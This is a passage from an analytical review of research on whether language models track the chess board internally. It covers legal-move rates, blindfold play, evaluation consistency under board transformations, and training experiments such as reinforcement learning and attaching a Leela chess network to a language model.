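The two sources agree almost exactly for three of the four models, while GPT-5.5 does better on ChessBench. Some of this agreement may be luck, because it depends on an assumed game length of 40 moves and Claude's summary doesn't include what input the models received in ChessBench's games. But the scores provide no evidence that illegal moves were more common on ChessBench than on the leaderboard.

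Claude's summary relies most on a different result, in which giving a version of Claude Opus the list of legal moves raised its legal-move rate from 8% to 73%. Claude took this as confirmation that the model couldn't work out the legal moves from the position. But on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4 makes legal moves 95.2% of the time without reasoning or a list, so the prompt or the answer format may have caused many of the failures behind the 8% rate. Even with the list, the model gave an illegal move more than a quarter of the time, and failures to copy a move from a list are weak evidence about a model's internal board.

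### Predictions that have failed, and one that hasn't

If language models learned chess as disconnected facts, they should make errors in unfamiliar middlegames. That prediction has failed for the best models when they are shown the board. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra play complete games against varied opponents and attempt an illegal move about once in 200 moves. Marcus's 2025 examples no longer represent how leading models play under these conditions.

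Part of the improvement comes from reasoning in writing, which lets a model check a move before committing to it. On the public leaderboard, GPT-5.4 makes legal moves 99.7% of the time at high effort and 93.2% without reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures are 96.2% and 90.1%. Some of these figures come from very few games (eight for GPT-5.4 without reasoning), but almost every model tested both ways plays legally more often with reasoning. At a rate of 93.2% legal moves, about 94% of 40-move games would contain at least one illegal attempt. This gap could support the fragments argument, if the answers without reasoning show what training on text produces and the written reasoning repairs it. However, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played legally 99.6% of the time without any reasoning.

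*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compared three generations of GPT models on positions sorted by how much relevant material the models had probably seen in training. Every generation made illegal moves least often in the most familiar positions and most often in the out-of-distribution ones. The legal moves were also of decent quality where the models had relevant experience. Unless the unfamiliar positions were also more complex, this pattern fits separate associations or a patchwork of heuristics better than one general procedure.

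### Playing without sight of the board

None of this shows whether a general-purpose model can keep track of a game, because the tester's program updates the FEN line after every turn. If White's king has moved and come back, for example, the line shows that White may no longer castle. A model could therefore play a legal game without remembering any earlier moves.

*ChessArena* tested this difference by using the same 1,000 positions with and without the board. The blindfold version gave the models only the moves, in conversations that averaged 47 turns. The table shows how often each model made a legal move when it was not given a list of legal moves. The first four models reason at length, and the others give short answers that may include a little reasoning.

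| Model | Board shown (%) | Moves only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5 | 44.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.5 | 78.5 |

The reasoning models did much worse without the board. DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to reconstruct the position in writing but had difficulty in long conversations, especially beyond 90 turns. Some reasoning models may also have reached their 16,384-token output limit. Providing a list of legal moves hid the problem almost completely. It raised DeepSeek-R1's rate in the blindfold version from 44.6% to 94.7%, although the model was presumably no better at tracking the pieces.

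The other three models did as well or better without the board, possibly because their training data contain far more game records than FEN lines, which makes moves the more familiar input. That would fit the early success of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. But when the experimenters read the replies, they found that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 mostly reacted to the latest move and seemed to be guessing. Their performance also changed little with the length of the conversation. A model that tracks the board but makes occasional mistakes should do worse as the game goes on, so the flat error rate suggests that they relied on something cruder, such as common replies to recent moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did seem to reconstruct the board, using few words.

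In the 2025 games, Acher set out to provoke illegal moves from o3 and succeeded after as few as four moves. This shows that such errors were possible, but not how common they were. If Acher gave o3 only the moves, as people usually do in a chat, the closest comparison is o3's blindfold rate of 86.9% in ChessArena. At that rate, o3 would make an illegal move within its first six moves in more than half of games. It should do better than that in an ordinary opening, because ChessArena's positions came much later in the game on average.

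The models in the table are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do far better. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) includes four games in which Fugu, a system from Sakana AI, played other models without a board or a list of legal moves. In one, both sides received the same opening as a list of moves, then played 55 moves between them from memory. All 55 were legal, and Fugu gave checkmate on move 33. The published record shows only the moves that counted, so the models may also have attempted illegal moves, and four games are too few to establish how often that happens.

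Fugu's opponent also made a mistake in that game. On move 18, Fugu moved a bishop from a3 to c5, where it still attacked a3. The opponent then moved its queen to a3 and lost it to the bishop with nothing in return. The opponent may have lost track of the bishop, or it may have tracked the bishop correctly and overlooked the capture. The queen's move was legal, so a count of illegal moves would not include the error in either case. An experimenter would have to ask the model where the pieces stood to tell which explanation was right.

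## Whether a model treats one position as one position

Another test for an internal board is to show a model the same position in two forms, such as a FEN line and a list of pieces, and compare its answers. A model that converts both into one representation of the board should give the same answer each time, even if it plays badly. If the model instead relies on separate associations, it may use different ones for each form and give conflicting answers.

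Playing strength is a weaker test of the two views, because a large enough stock of associations could produce strong moves, and a model that tracks every piece could still choose weak ones. The compression test for transcript-trained models checks consistency by comparing a model's predictions after two move orders that reach the same position. But a model that rated every position as even would also be consistent, so consistency is weak evidence unless the answers are also fairly accurate.

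### Which changes preserve the game

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six general-purpose models with four changes to a position that should either leave its value the same or reverse it.

| Change | Example | When the two positions are exactly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| FEN line rewritten in words | `K` on g1 becomes "King g1" | Always |
| Colour swap | White knight on g1 becomes black knight on g8 | Always, with the players' roles exchanged |
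| Left-right mirror | White knight on g1 moves to b1 | If neither side may castle |
| Half-turn of the board | White knight on g1 moves to b8 | If there are no pawns and neither side may castle |

The half-turn doesn't work because pawns move in only one direction. A white pawn on e2 would land on d7, one step from becoming a queen. The mirror keeps pawns on their own rows, but it moves White's king from e1 to d1, where the standard rules don't allow castling. The colour swap avoids both problems. A white pawn on e2 becomes a black pawn on e7 with the same path ahead of it, and each side's castling rights pass to the other side along with its pieces.

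Only the first change gives the model exactly the same position. A model with a perfect internal board could still misjudge a mirrored position, because it has learned from far more games with a castled king on g1 than with one on b1. The other three changes therefore test whether a model's knowledge carries over to new arrangements, which demands more than having a single internal board.

### How far the evaluations moved

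Hu and colleagues asked the models to score positions from White's side in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Of the six models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering. The researchers tested each change on 500 pairs of positions. The pairs for the format test came from the first 20 moves of real games, counting each player's moves separately. The rest came from random play, so that memorised games wouldn't help. For the half-turn, the researchers also removed all the pawns.

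To swap the colours in a position, the study's program reverses the order of the eight rows, swaps capital and small letters, and gives the move to the other player. In one example, the last row of the original, `2BK4`, becomes the first row of the new line, `2bk4`. White's score should keep its size and change its sign.

| | Original | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| FEN | `4q2r/2pbnpnp/pr2k3/1pP4N/N3p1Pp/P1P1P2B/R4R2/2BK4 b - - 1 32` | `2bk4/r4r2/p1p1p2b/n3P1pP/1Pp4n/PR2K3/2PBNPNP/4Q2R w - - 1 32` |
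| Stockfish | −447 | +425 |
| DeepSeek Chat | −150 | +150 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −450 | −450 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | −280 | −280 |

Claude's first score was almost the same as Stockfish's, but after the swap Claude still scored Black as winning. DeepSeek's scores were much less accurate but perfectly consistent.

The next table shows the percentage of pairs for which each model's two scores were within 300 centipawns (roughly the value of a knight or bishop) of each other, after allowing for the change of sign in colour swaps. Refusals, failed requests and forced-checkmate scores count against the model.

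| Model | Format (%) | Colour swap (%) | Mirror (%) | Half-turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.4 | 71.0 | 73.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.4 | 75.4 | 65.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 93.0 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 88.2 | 50.0 | 71.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.8 | 32.2 | 27.2 | 3.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54.2 | 34.0 | 42.8 | 10.6 |

GPT-5.1's scores changed by an average of 48 centipawns when the format changed, 181 when the board was mirrored and 217 when the colours were swapped. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the averages were 476, 517 and 786. These averages exclude refusals and claims of forced mate. That makes them useless for the half-turn, where only 32 of DeepSeek's 500 pairs would remain.

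Lost castling rights don't explain the failures. The mirror removed them in 349 pairs and the half-turn in 223, but the experimenters kept only pairs that Stockfish scored within 80 centipawns of each other.

Models did best on the format test, the only one that repeats the same position. This supports the view that the stronger models use a single board. But the test was also the easiest, because positions so early in a game are usually close to level, and a model that scored them all near zero would pass.

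Moderate differences in score between equivalent positions are weak evidence that a model represents them as separate boards. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Méndez and others in which Stockfish, searching ten single moves deep, often gave equivalent positions different scores. Martin, Acher and others repeated that study and found the engine much more consistent when it searched deeper. Stockfish stores one exact board, so its inconsistency came from shallow search, and the same could be true of a language model that scores a position without searching ahead.

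After the half-turn, the six models refused to score 1,367 positions. In 1,324 of those replies they called the position illegal or impossible, and in 818 they reported more than one king for one side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reported white kings on both d1 and e1, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. Identifying the pieces on a board takes no calculation, so these replies are stronger evidence than any of the scores that the models lack a dependable representation of the board.

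### Five hundred impossible positions

Hu and colleagues also gave the models 500 illegal positions, with faults such as two white kings, no black king or a white pawn on the first row. They told each model to check for such faults and to return no score if it found one.

| Model | Illegal positions rejected (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2 |
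| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2 |

In one position, White had a pawn on g1. The instructions listed pawns on the first row as a fault, but DeepSeek Chat scored the position at +10,000, which means a completely won game for White, and GPT-5.1, Claude and Grok also scored it. This resembles the gap Marcus describes between stating a rule and applying it, except that here the models didn't have to recall the rule.

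However, a model that scores an impossible position may still have an internal representation of the board. Stockfish scored the same position +511, because it calculates without first checking whether the position could occur. The test measures whether a model checks for faults when told to.

A model can also reject many illegal positions because it rejects too many positions in general. Grok gave a score to 222 of the 500 illegal positions, but in the half-turn test it refused to score at least one of the two legal positions in 387 of 500 pairs. It was evidently poor at telling legal positions from illegal ones, and making it stricter or more lenient wouldn't have fixed that.

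### Rebuilding the board from the moves

These tests all show the model the position. Other tests check whether it can work out the position from a game record by asking it to write out the final board. *ChessGPT* (2023) set this task early on, and its examples include a 36-move game. Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark (2025) gives a model the moves in PGN and requires the exact FEN line. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) cites PGN2FEN as showing that models fail to reconstruct the board over long games.

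An exact match is a harsh standard, and counting correct squares is a misleading one. A board with one king missing has more than 98% of its squares right, but nobody could play chess on it. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, therefore score a predicted board by the moves it allows. They use two measures:

- Precision is the chance that a random sequence of moves, legal from the predicted board, is also legal from the true one.
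- Recall is the chance that a random sequence legal from the true board is also legal from the predicted one.

In the game 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Bc5 4.Ke2 Ke7 5.Ke1 Ke8, both kings step forward and back, so neither side can castle. If a model puts every piece on the right square but writes that White may still castle, a count of correct squares would miss the error. Comparing legal moves would reveal it, because White has 32 in the true position and 33 on the predicted board. For sequences of one move, precision is 32/33, or about 97%, and recall is 100%.

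Harang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 10,000 human games from Lichess, cut off after 5 to 50 moves. For sequences of four moves, the model's average precision fell from about 0.6 in the shortest games to about 0.015 in the longest. If each move in a sequence has the same chance p of being legal on the true board, precision over four moves is p⁴, so p fell from about 88% to about 35%. These averages could come from a mixture of perfect boards and useless ones. They also report that the chance of a legal next move stayed near one, which is hard to reconcile with a four-move precision of 0.015.

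The decline shows that the boards GPT-4o wrote got much worse as games got longer. It is weaker evidence that the model lost track of the pieces, because a model could track them and still make mistakes when writing the FEN line. Harang and colleagues also warn that the wording of the prompt, or a request to reason step by step, can substantially change the board a model writes.

GPT-5 did much better on shorter sequences of moves. In one ChessQA task, a model receives a FEN line and up to 15 single moves, and has to write the new FEN line exactly. About 300 of the 1,100 questions in ChessQA's category for basic rules come from this task, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97% on the category. Even if all of its mistakes had been in those 300 questions, it would have updated at least 87% of the boards correctly. But the prompt gave it the position to start from, and 15 single moves is a small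 part of a game.

### Rules, tactics and commentary

ChessQA also shows whether different kinds of chess knowledge improve together. It has 3,500 questions in five categories.

| Category | Typical question | Questions | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | List every legal move | 1,100 | Near 0% |
| Motifs | Find the pins or forks | 600 | Near 0% |
| Short tactics | Find the one winning move | 900 | Near 0% |
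| Position judgment | Pick the engine's score from five options | 500 | 20% |
| Semantic | Pick the true comment from four | 400 | 25% |

Wen and colleagues tested 15 models, some of them both with and without reasoning. GPT-5 with reasoning came first with 79.3% overall. It scored 97% on the structural questions and 40% on position judgment, where guessing would give 20%. Short tactics were the hardest category, averaging 17.4% across models. GPT-5 must have solved more than half of the short tactics to reach its overall score.

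The model that did best on the rules was therefore also far above average at tactics, but its judgment of whole positions was much weaker. This unevenness doesn't support the fragments argument. A program that tracked the board exactly but couldn't search would list every legal move but fail most of the puzzles. Human beginners also learn the rules long before they can judge a position.

Some models also misread the board in questions that seem to be about something else, which is more telling. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented pieces in its wrong answers. They also found sound analysis followed by a different, worse move. Adding a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt significantly improved the results, so part of what looks like weak tactics is trouble with reading FEN.

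Commentary seems less closely tied to the choice of move. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) examined the explanations that language models wrote for endgame puzzles. In rook endings, models chose the correct move 9.2% of the time when the explanation mentioned the expected theme and 14.3% when it didn't. In pawn endings, the figures were 14.0% and 11.1%. Models chose so few correct moves that even a close link between commentary and play would be hard to see. Explanations that mentioned the theme did make it easier to work out which move the model had chosen.

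### Other reasons for inconsistent answers

A model with a single internal representation of the board could still contradict itself because of how it receives the position or produces the answer. Four such explanations are plausible, and the results count against some more than others.

Some of these errors could be arithmetic slips, since reading FEN involves counting empty squares, and scoring a position involves adding up pieces and choosing a sign. A sign error could explain Claude's −450 after the colour swap. Claude also put White's chance of winning at 15% both times, so it either believed that the wrong side was ahead or made the second number fit the first. Miscounting empty squares is a poor explanation for the half-turn, because it would shift a piece to a neighbouring square but wouldn't give White a second king.

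Tokens may make FEN harder to read, but they can't be the main cause of the largest failures. Software may cut a run of letters such as `pppp` into one token and a mixed row into several, so a model doesn't receive a FEN line square by square. However, rewriting the line in words changes nearly all the tokens, and GPT-5.1 still gave consistent scores 97.4% of the time. The colour swap also changes the letter for every piece, yet it disrupted the scores far less than the half-turn did. Tracking errors also occur without awkward tokens. Walker and Lyons gave each move its own token, and their networks still made many more mistakes in random games than in human ones.

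The explanation that the arrangements were unfamiliar fits the half-turn best. FEN lists Black's side of the board first, so a typical line begins with small letters and ends with capitals. The colour swap and the mirror keep that pattern, but the half-turn reverses it. In 444 of the 500 turned positions, White's king stood on one of the last two rows. The positions also had no pawns, which is unusual, but the models had refused only 355 of them before the turn.

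Unfamiliarity is compatible with the fragments argument, though. Decoding a FEN line takes the same steps wherever the kings stand, so a model with a general procedure for it should read both versions about equally well. The failures suggest that these models had learned to read FEN partly through patterns tied to the usual arrangement. They don't show that the models' knowledge of the rules is similarly fragmented, because a model that misreads the position can't apply the rules to it.

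The models may have had too little chance to reason. Five of the six had to answer at once, which left them no room to decode the line row by row. In ChessQA, turning on reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.7 percentage points, and GPT-5's rose from 44.0% to 79.3%. *sydney can play chess and kind of keep track of the board* gives older, anecdotal evidence from two games against a chatbot. The chatbot attempted illegal moves from move 19 of the first game. In the second, it was told to repeat all the earlier moves on every turn, and none of its 28 moves was illegal.

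Gemini 2.5 Flash is the one exception in the stability study, since it reasoned but was still among the least consistent models. However, it differed from the other models in many ways, and 144 of its requests ran out of tokens before it answered. Hu and colleagues didn't run any model both with and without reasoning, so a lack of reasoning may have caused most of the inconsistency they found. Based on GPT-5's results in ChessQA, a strong reasoning model would probably read many of the turned boards correctly.

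## Experiments that change the training or the input

Finished models differ in data, size and training, so comparing them can't show what would connect scattered chess knowledge. An experimenter who trains a model can change one of these and keep the rest the same. If training on text leaves a model's chess knowledge in fragments, some change to the data, the training objective or the input should turn a model that can recite the rules into one that follows them. Researchers have tried all three kinds of change, but most of their experiments changed several things at once.

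### Games mixed with writing about chess

The most direct attempt to join the two kinds of text is *ChessGPT*. The project took RedPajama, an open language model with about 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on a large chess collection, which included:

- 17.5 million games from Lichess, 440,000 by professionals and 3 million between chess programs
- about 8,000 chess books, 73,200 blog articles and 140,000 forum posts
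- 245,000 games with written commentary
- 1.9 million program-generated exercises, such as converting a list of moves into FEN or predicting the legal moves

The researchers added the exercises because they expected a model to have trouble learning the rules from prose alone.

| Test | RedPajama (%) | ChessGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal end square, short real games | 23.2 | 99.5 |
| Legal end square, long synthetic games | 42.2 | 92.8 |
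| Similarity to the true FEN line, long games in UCI notation | 3.8 | 85.7 |
| Similarity to the true FEN line, long games in PGN | 8.9 | 95.4 |
| Checkmate in one move, with a hint | 0.0 | 71.4 |

The gains are very large, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the books from the effects of the games and exercises. Some of the exercises also trained the model on the same conversions that the table tests. The similarity score counts matching characters, so 95.4% doesn't mean that 95.4% of the boards were right. RedPajama's scores below 10% suggest that it wasn't writing FEN lines at all, since even giving the starting position as the answer would score higher on most boards.

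ChessGPT learned to connect only some English text to its moves. Telling it that one side could give checkmate in one move raised the share of mates it found from 26.5% to 71.4%. Changing the players' stated Elo ratings had almost no effect on the quality of its moves, which averaged 59.4 for ratings of 700 to 1000 and 59.8 for ratings of 2700 to 3000, on a scale where random moves score about 50. The game records it trained on list the ratings beside the moves, but the model apparently hadn't learned how ratings relate to play. Karvonen's much smaller chess model had learned to estimate players' strength from the moves alone.

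The same project trained a separate model, ChessCLIP, to match positions with the comments people had written about them. Given four comments, it picked the right one 63.6% of the time, compared with 38.8% for ChessGPT. But this training did little to teach it how to play. It found only 2.9% of the checkmates, even though it chose from a list of legal moves. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of comments about checkmate in one.

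### A thousand to a million examples

In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) asked how many examples a small language model needs to learn legal moves. He finetuned two models, with 28 million and 125 million parameters, on 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples. Each example gave the pieces and their squares, as in "h1:K, a2:P, g2:P", and the move White played. The models didn't have to work out the position from earlier moves, and the examples didn't explain the rules in words.

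Before finetuning, neither model made a legal move in 1,000 test positions. Eight other models, including one with 8 billion parameters, also made none. All ten probably scored zero because they were unfamiliar with the answer format as well as ignorant of the rules. After finetuning, the small models proposed legal moves, and they made fewer impossible ones with more examples.

Repetition in the data makes this result hard to interpret. Fauber's pool contained 10 million examples but only about 80,000 different combinations of board and move, so each occurred about 125 times on average. A random sample of a million examples would include many of the positions in the test. Larger training sets may have helped partly because they covered more of the test, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from learning general rules.

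### Showing the position instead of the moves

Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, tested whether showing a model the position helps. They trained two small networks of equal size, one on move lists (PGN) and one on board positions (FEN), and finetuned a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model on FEN. All three made legal moves nearly 100% of the time. The PGN network chose Stockfish's top move in 40% of positions, the Llama model in 58% and the small FEN network in just over 60%. The Llama model's estimated Elo was 2630, about 500 points above the PGN network's.

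Junkin and Nathanson argue that the PGN network does worse because it has to learn two tasks, reconstructing the board and choosing a move. That is plausible, but the networks also learned from different data. The FEN data paired each position with Stockfish's best move, while the PGN data consisted of games in which full-strength Stockfish played White against programs of varying strength. The small FEN network could also attend to the whole input, whereas the PGN network could attend only to earlier characters. The Llama model's legal-move rate of 99.91% is weak evidence that it had learned the rules, because the FEN prompts listed the legal moves.

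The Llama model had learned from ordinary text before it saw any chess positions, but this gave it no visible advantage over the small FEN network. It also failed to learn from FEN with the usual tokenizer, which merged neighbouring letters such as "pk", a black pawn beside a black king, into one token. Training succeeded once Junkin and Nathanson gave every character its own token. A model can therefore have great difficulty learning to read a position even when the prompt contains all of it.

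*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* shows how strong a network can become when it reads positions and learns from an excellent teacher. Stockfish evaluated every legal move in about 530 million positions from Lichess games, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict Stockfish's estimate, Q(s, a), of the chance of winning after move a in position s. To play, a program listed the legal moves and chose

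move = the legal a with the largest predicted Q(s, a)

The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs, which are separate pools of opponents. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles began from a position in its training data, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers.

None of this tests whether the network follows the rules, because the program never let it choose an illegal move. Mészáros and colleagues did test this, with a network of the same size that had no such filter.

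### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning changes the objective. A model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. Most of the chess studies use a method called GRPO, or a variant of it. If the answers to one position earn rewards r₁ to r_G, GRPO gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer earns the same reward, all the differences from the mean are zero, so the model learns nothing. This happens when the model is rewarded for finding the right move but never finds it.

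In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three general-purpose models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each prompt gave the position in FEN, the legal moves and a reminder of the rules. Rewarding only the best move failed completely for two of the models. Rewarding each move by its estimated chance of winning usually worked better, but every model levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of puzzles. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had solved 66.5% of a different set of puzzles, and the company has not described any reinforcement learning on chess for that model.

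*ChessArena* reports the opposite result. Qwen3-8B did much worse when trained with a graded reward for move quality than with a reward that had a few fixed levels. The two findings may be compatible, because the reward that worked in *ChessArena* gave credit for legal moves, while Hwang and colleagues' reward for the best move gave none for a move that was merely legal. Both studies rewarded the correct answer format, but in *ChessArena* a model could also be rewarded for its moves before it played well.

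Kshirsagar gives the clearest evidence that reward can improve rule-following without improving play. His Qwen3-14B model first learned to imitate written explanations of chess positions, after which 38% of its moves were legal. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised this to 52%. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice barely changed, from 9% to 10%. An illegal move, an unreadable answer or a false claim of checkmate earned −1, and other legal moves earned

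reward = e^(−loss/120)

where the loss is how many centipawns worse the move is than Stockfish's best. The best move earns 1, and a move that costs a pawn earns about 0.43. Before training by reward, the model wrongly announced checkmate in 28 of 100 test positions, and afterwards it never did. With only 100 positions, the size of the gain in legal moves is uncertain, but the direction makes sense, because any legal move avoided the penalty.

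### Why the gains level off

Hwang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of chess knowledge in the original models. They gave six untrained versions of the models a FEN line and one to five moves, and asked for the new FEN line. Every version scored 0.0%. When the same models had to choose the better of two moves, the best score was 53.7%, barely above guessing. Before the reinforcement learning, they also finetuned two models on 1,000 examples of reasoning by o3. The models wrote fuller analyses, but one reached a similar plateau and the other did worse than before.

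A score of zero may partly reflect difficulty in writing FEN, and Hwang and colleagues didn't vary how much chess the models had learned beforehand. Shen, Li and colleagues varied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They trained networks from scratch on different amounts of human play, then gave them the same kind of reinforcement learning on puzzles. Across 36 combinations, the networks that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning also solved more puzzles afterwards. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between the earlier prediction loss and the later puzzle score was between −0.93 and −0.99. Networks that had learned from more games also tended to improve faster.

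This supports the view that earlier knowledge limits what reward can add. But that knowledge came from game records, so the result gives no reason to expect the same benefit from training on more text about the rules. Shen and colleagues also found that reward sometimes raised a correct move on a hard puzzle from below 5% probability into the network's top three, so it did more than strengthen moves the network already favored. On other hard puzzles, it reinforced a wrong move. For the larger networks, the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt rose, while the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed, so much of the gain came from finding solutions more reliably.

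Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, varied the chess data a model trains on just before reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15 million tokens of each kind of data and showed it the board as a text diagram. Examples that contained only a best move, or a line of four to six good moves and an evaluation, worked better than examples full of prose. Training on one prose dataset, which described a correct search through possible moves, made the model worse.

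Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that much of the prose consisted of stock phrases that were so easy to predict that they offered little to learn about chess. After a short training run, a small model gave more than 99.5% probability to 71% of the tokens in the written searches, compared with 24% in the lines of moves. The prose still had some use, since adding a little of every dataset to the moves helped.

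### Whether written reasoning serves as a board

If written reasoning helps because the model writes the board down, it should help most when the prompt contains only moves. But reasoning also raises the legal-move rate when the prompt already shows the board, and writing the board down can't fully explain that. In that case, writing may help the model decode the FEN line or compare several moves.

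The blindfold games in *ChessArena* suggest that a written board helps only if the model can keep it accurate. Of the models that tried to reconstruct the position, only o3 did so satisfactorily, and o3 also made the most legal moves when the models weren't given a list of legal moves. The models differ in many other ways, but Hwang and colleagues' results also support this explanation, because a model that can't update a FEN line after five moves would soon fill its written board with errors.

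Reasoning can also help when a model doesn't write out the board. Shen and colleagues' networks use no words and write only lists of moves that could follow. For the larger networks, training on these lists improved the chance of finding a solution within 16 attempts more than training on answers alone. The lists serve as a search through possible moves, although the networks still struggled with continuations longer than five moves.

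In other experiments, the reasoning had little influence on the move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues first trained a model to name the best move immediately. Reinforcement learning then improved its play, but its final answers often had no connection to the reasoning before them. Training on lines of several moves instead produced similar strength, and the reasoning matched the answers. Another language model judged whether they matched, so the measure is imperfect. Kshirsagar removed all of his model's silent thoughts after reinforcement learning, and its legal-move rate fell only from 58% to 57%, although the FEN line was still in the prompt.

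Editing the board that a model writes out would directly test whether the model uses it to choose moves. An experimenter could give the model only the moves, let it write out the position, and then delete a pawn from that text before the model chooses its next move. If the model then moves a piece through the empty square, it is using the written board. If it plays as though the pawn were still there, it is relying on the move record or on an internal board.

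### Connecting a language model to a chess network

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, gave a language model access to a network that could already play. Their system, Queen, combines SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model with little chess training, and a 240-million-parameter network from Leela Chess Zero. Leela reads the FEN line, and added attention layers let SmolLM3 use Leela's activations for each square as it writes. Training had three stages:

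1. The researchers kept both networks fixed and trained the connection, along with new tokens for pieces and squares. The training questions asked what stood on a square or which moves were legal, first in the current position and then after up to eight more moves.
2. They trained the system on about 8,400 explanations of positions by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This gave it a rating of 1782.
3. In each of seven rounds, the system analysed the positions after three candidate moves. Another language model combined the analyses into an explanation of the original position, and the system learned from the explanations that improved on its own.

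After the first stage, the system correctly answered 99.97% of questions about the pieces, for both current and later positions. On questions about legal moves, captures and checks, it scored 98.97% for current positions and 96.07% for later ones. After the third stage, it was rated 2697 based on 32 games against eight chess programs. In the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071.

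Bhaskar and colleagues rated a version without Leela at 514. They tested it after the second stage, so the right comparison is with the complete system's rating of 1782. Comparing it with 2697 exaggerates Leela's effect.

| Version after the second stage | Rating | Puzzles with no mistake on the first move (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 1782 | 73.9 |
| Without Leela, with the pieces listed in text | 514* | 9.7 |
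| With Leela, but without the first stage | 514* | 1.3 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives a rating of 514* to a model that lost all 32 games, so 514* appears to be the bottom of the scale rather than a measure of how weak a version is.

Without Leela, SmolLM3 couldn't learn to play well from a list of pieces and this amount of training. The list contained the whole position, so missing information doesn't explain the failure. Removing Leela took away help with reading the board, but it also took away chess skill, because Leela's activations contain information about good moves and, as Jenner and colleagues found, about later moves in a line. The result therefore doesn't show that SmolLM3 failed because it had no internal board. Replacing Leela with a network trained only to report pieces and legal moves would separate the two effects.

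The version with Leela but without the first stage is more relevant to the fragments argument. A network with expert chess knowledge was attached to the language model throughout, but the system played terribly until training on questions taught it to use that knowledge. At least in this design, having chess knowledge and language in one system was not enough to link them.

Queen's explanations remain weaker than its moves. It avoided a mistake on the first move in 97.1% of ordinary positions, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when GPT-5.6 Sol graded both models' explanations for their use of chess concepts, it gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol may have favoured its own writing, but Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that Queen invents tactical patterns. Marcus gives the opposite example, of a model that correctly explained how the queen moves and then moved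 it wrongly.

### Whether text about the rules improves play

Models followed the rules better when they were given examples of legal play, exercises about legal moves or a penalty for illegal ones. Smaller hints about the board helped less. Toshniwal and colleagues found that piece letters in the training games helped mainly when there were few games, and training a board probe alongside a model made the model at best modestly sounder. Models that used FEN instead of PGN, or learned from Stockfish's evaluations, played much better, but those experiments can't show that they followed the rules better, because nearly all moves were already legal or a program supplied the legal moves.

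No experiment here shows that reading about the rules improves play. ChessGPT read thousands of chess books, but it also learned from millions of games and exercises. Hwang and colleagues' models were reminded of the rules in every prompt and still levelled off, although the prompts also listed the legal moves, so the reminder could add little. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version of Queen on explanations that a program had assembled from templates and engine analysis. This version was rated 2115 after the second stage, against 1782 for the version that learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's prose. The two sets of explanations differed in their moves as well as their wording, so this doesn't prove that templates teach better, but it does show that Queen could reach the higher rating without fluent prose.

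Most of this prose concerned good moves, not legal ones. The missing experiment would work better with an invented rule, such as a ban on bishops entering the corner squares, because every large model has already seen the real rules in both prose and games. Researchers could train one copy of a model on articles that state the rule, another on games that follow it and a third on both, then have all three play from positions where a bishop can reach a corner. Berglund and colleagues' experiment with written instructions suggests that the articles alone might teach a model to follow the rule if it had already seen similar rules both stated and followed. If the first copy could recite the rule but kept moving bishops into the corners, that would be much better evidence for Marcus's claim than an illegal move in an ordinary game.
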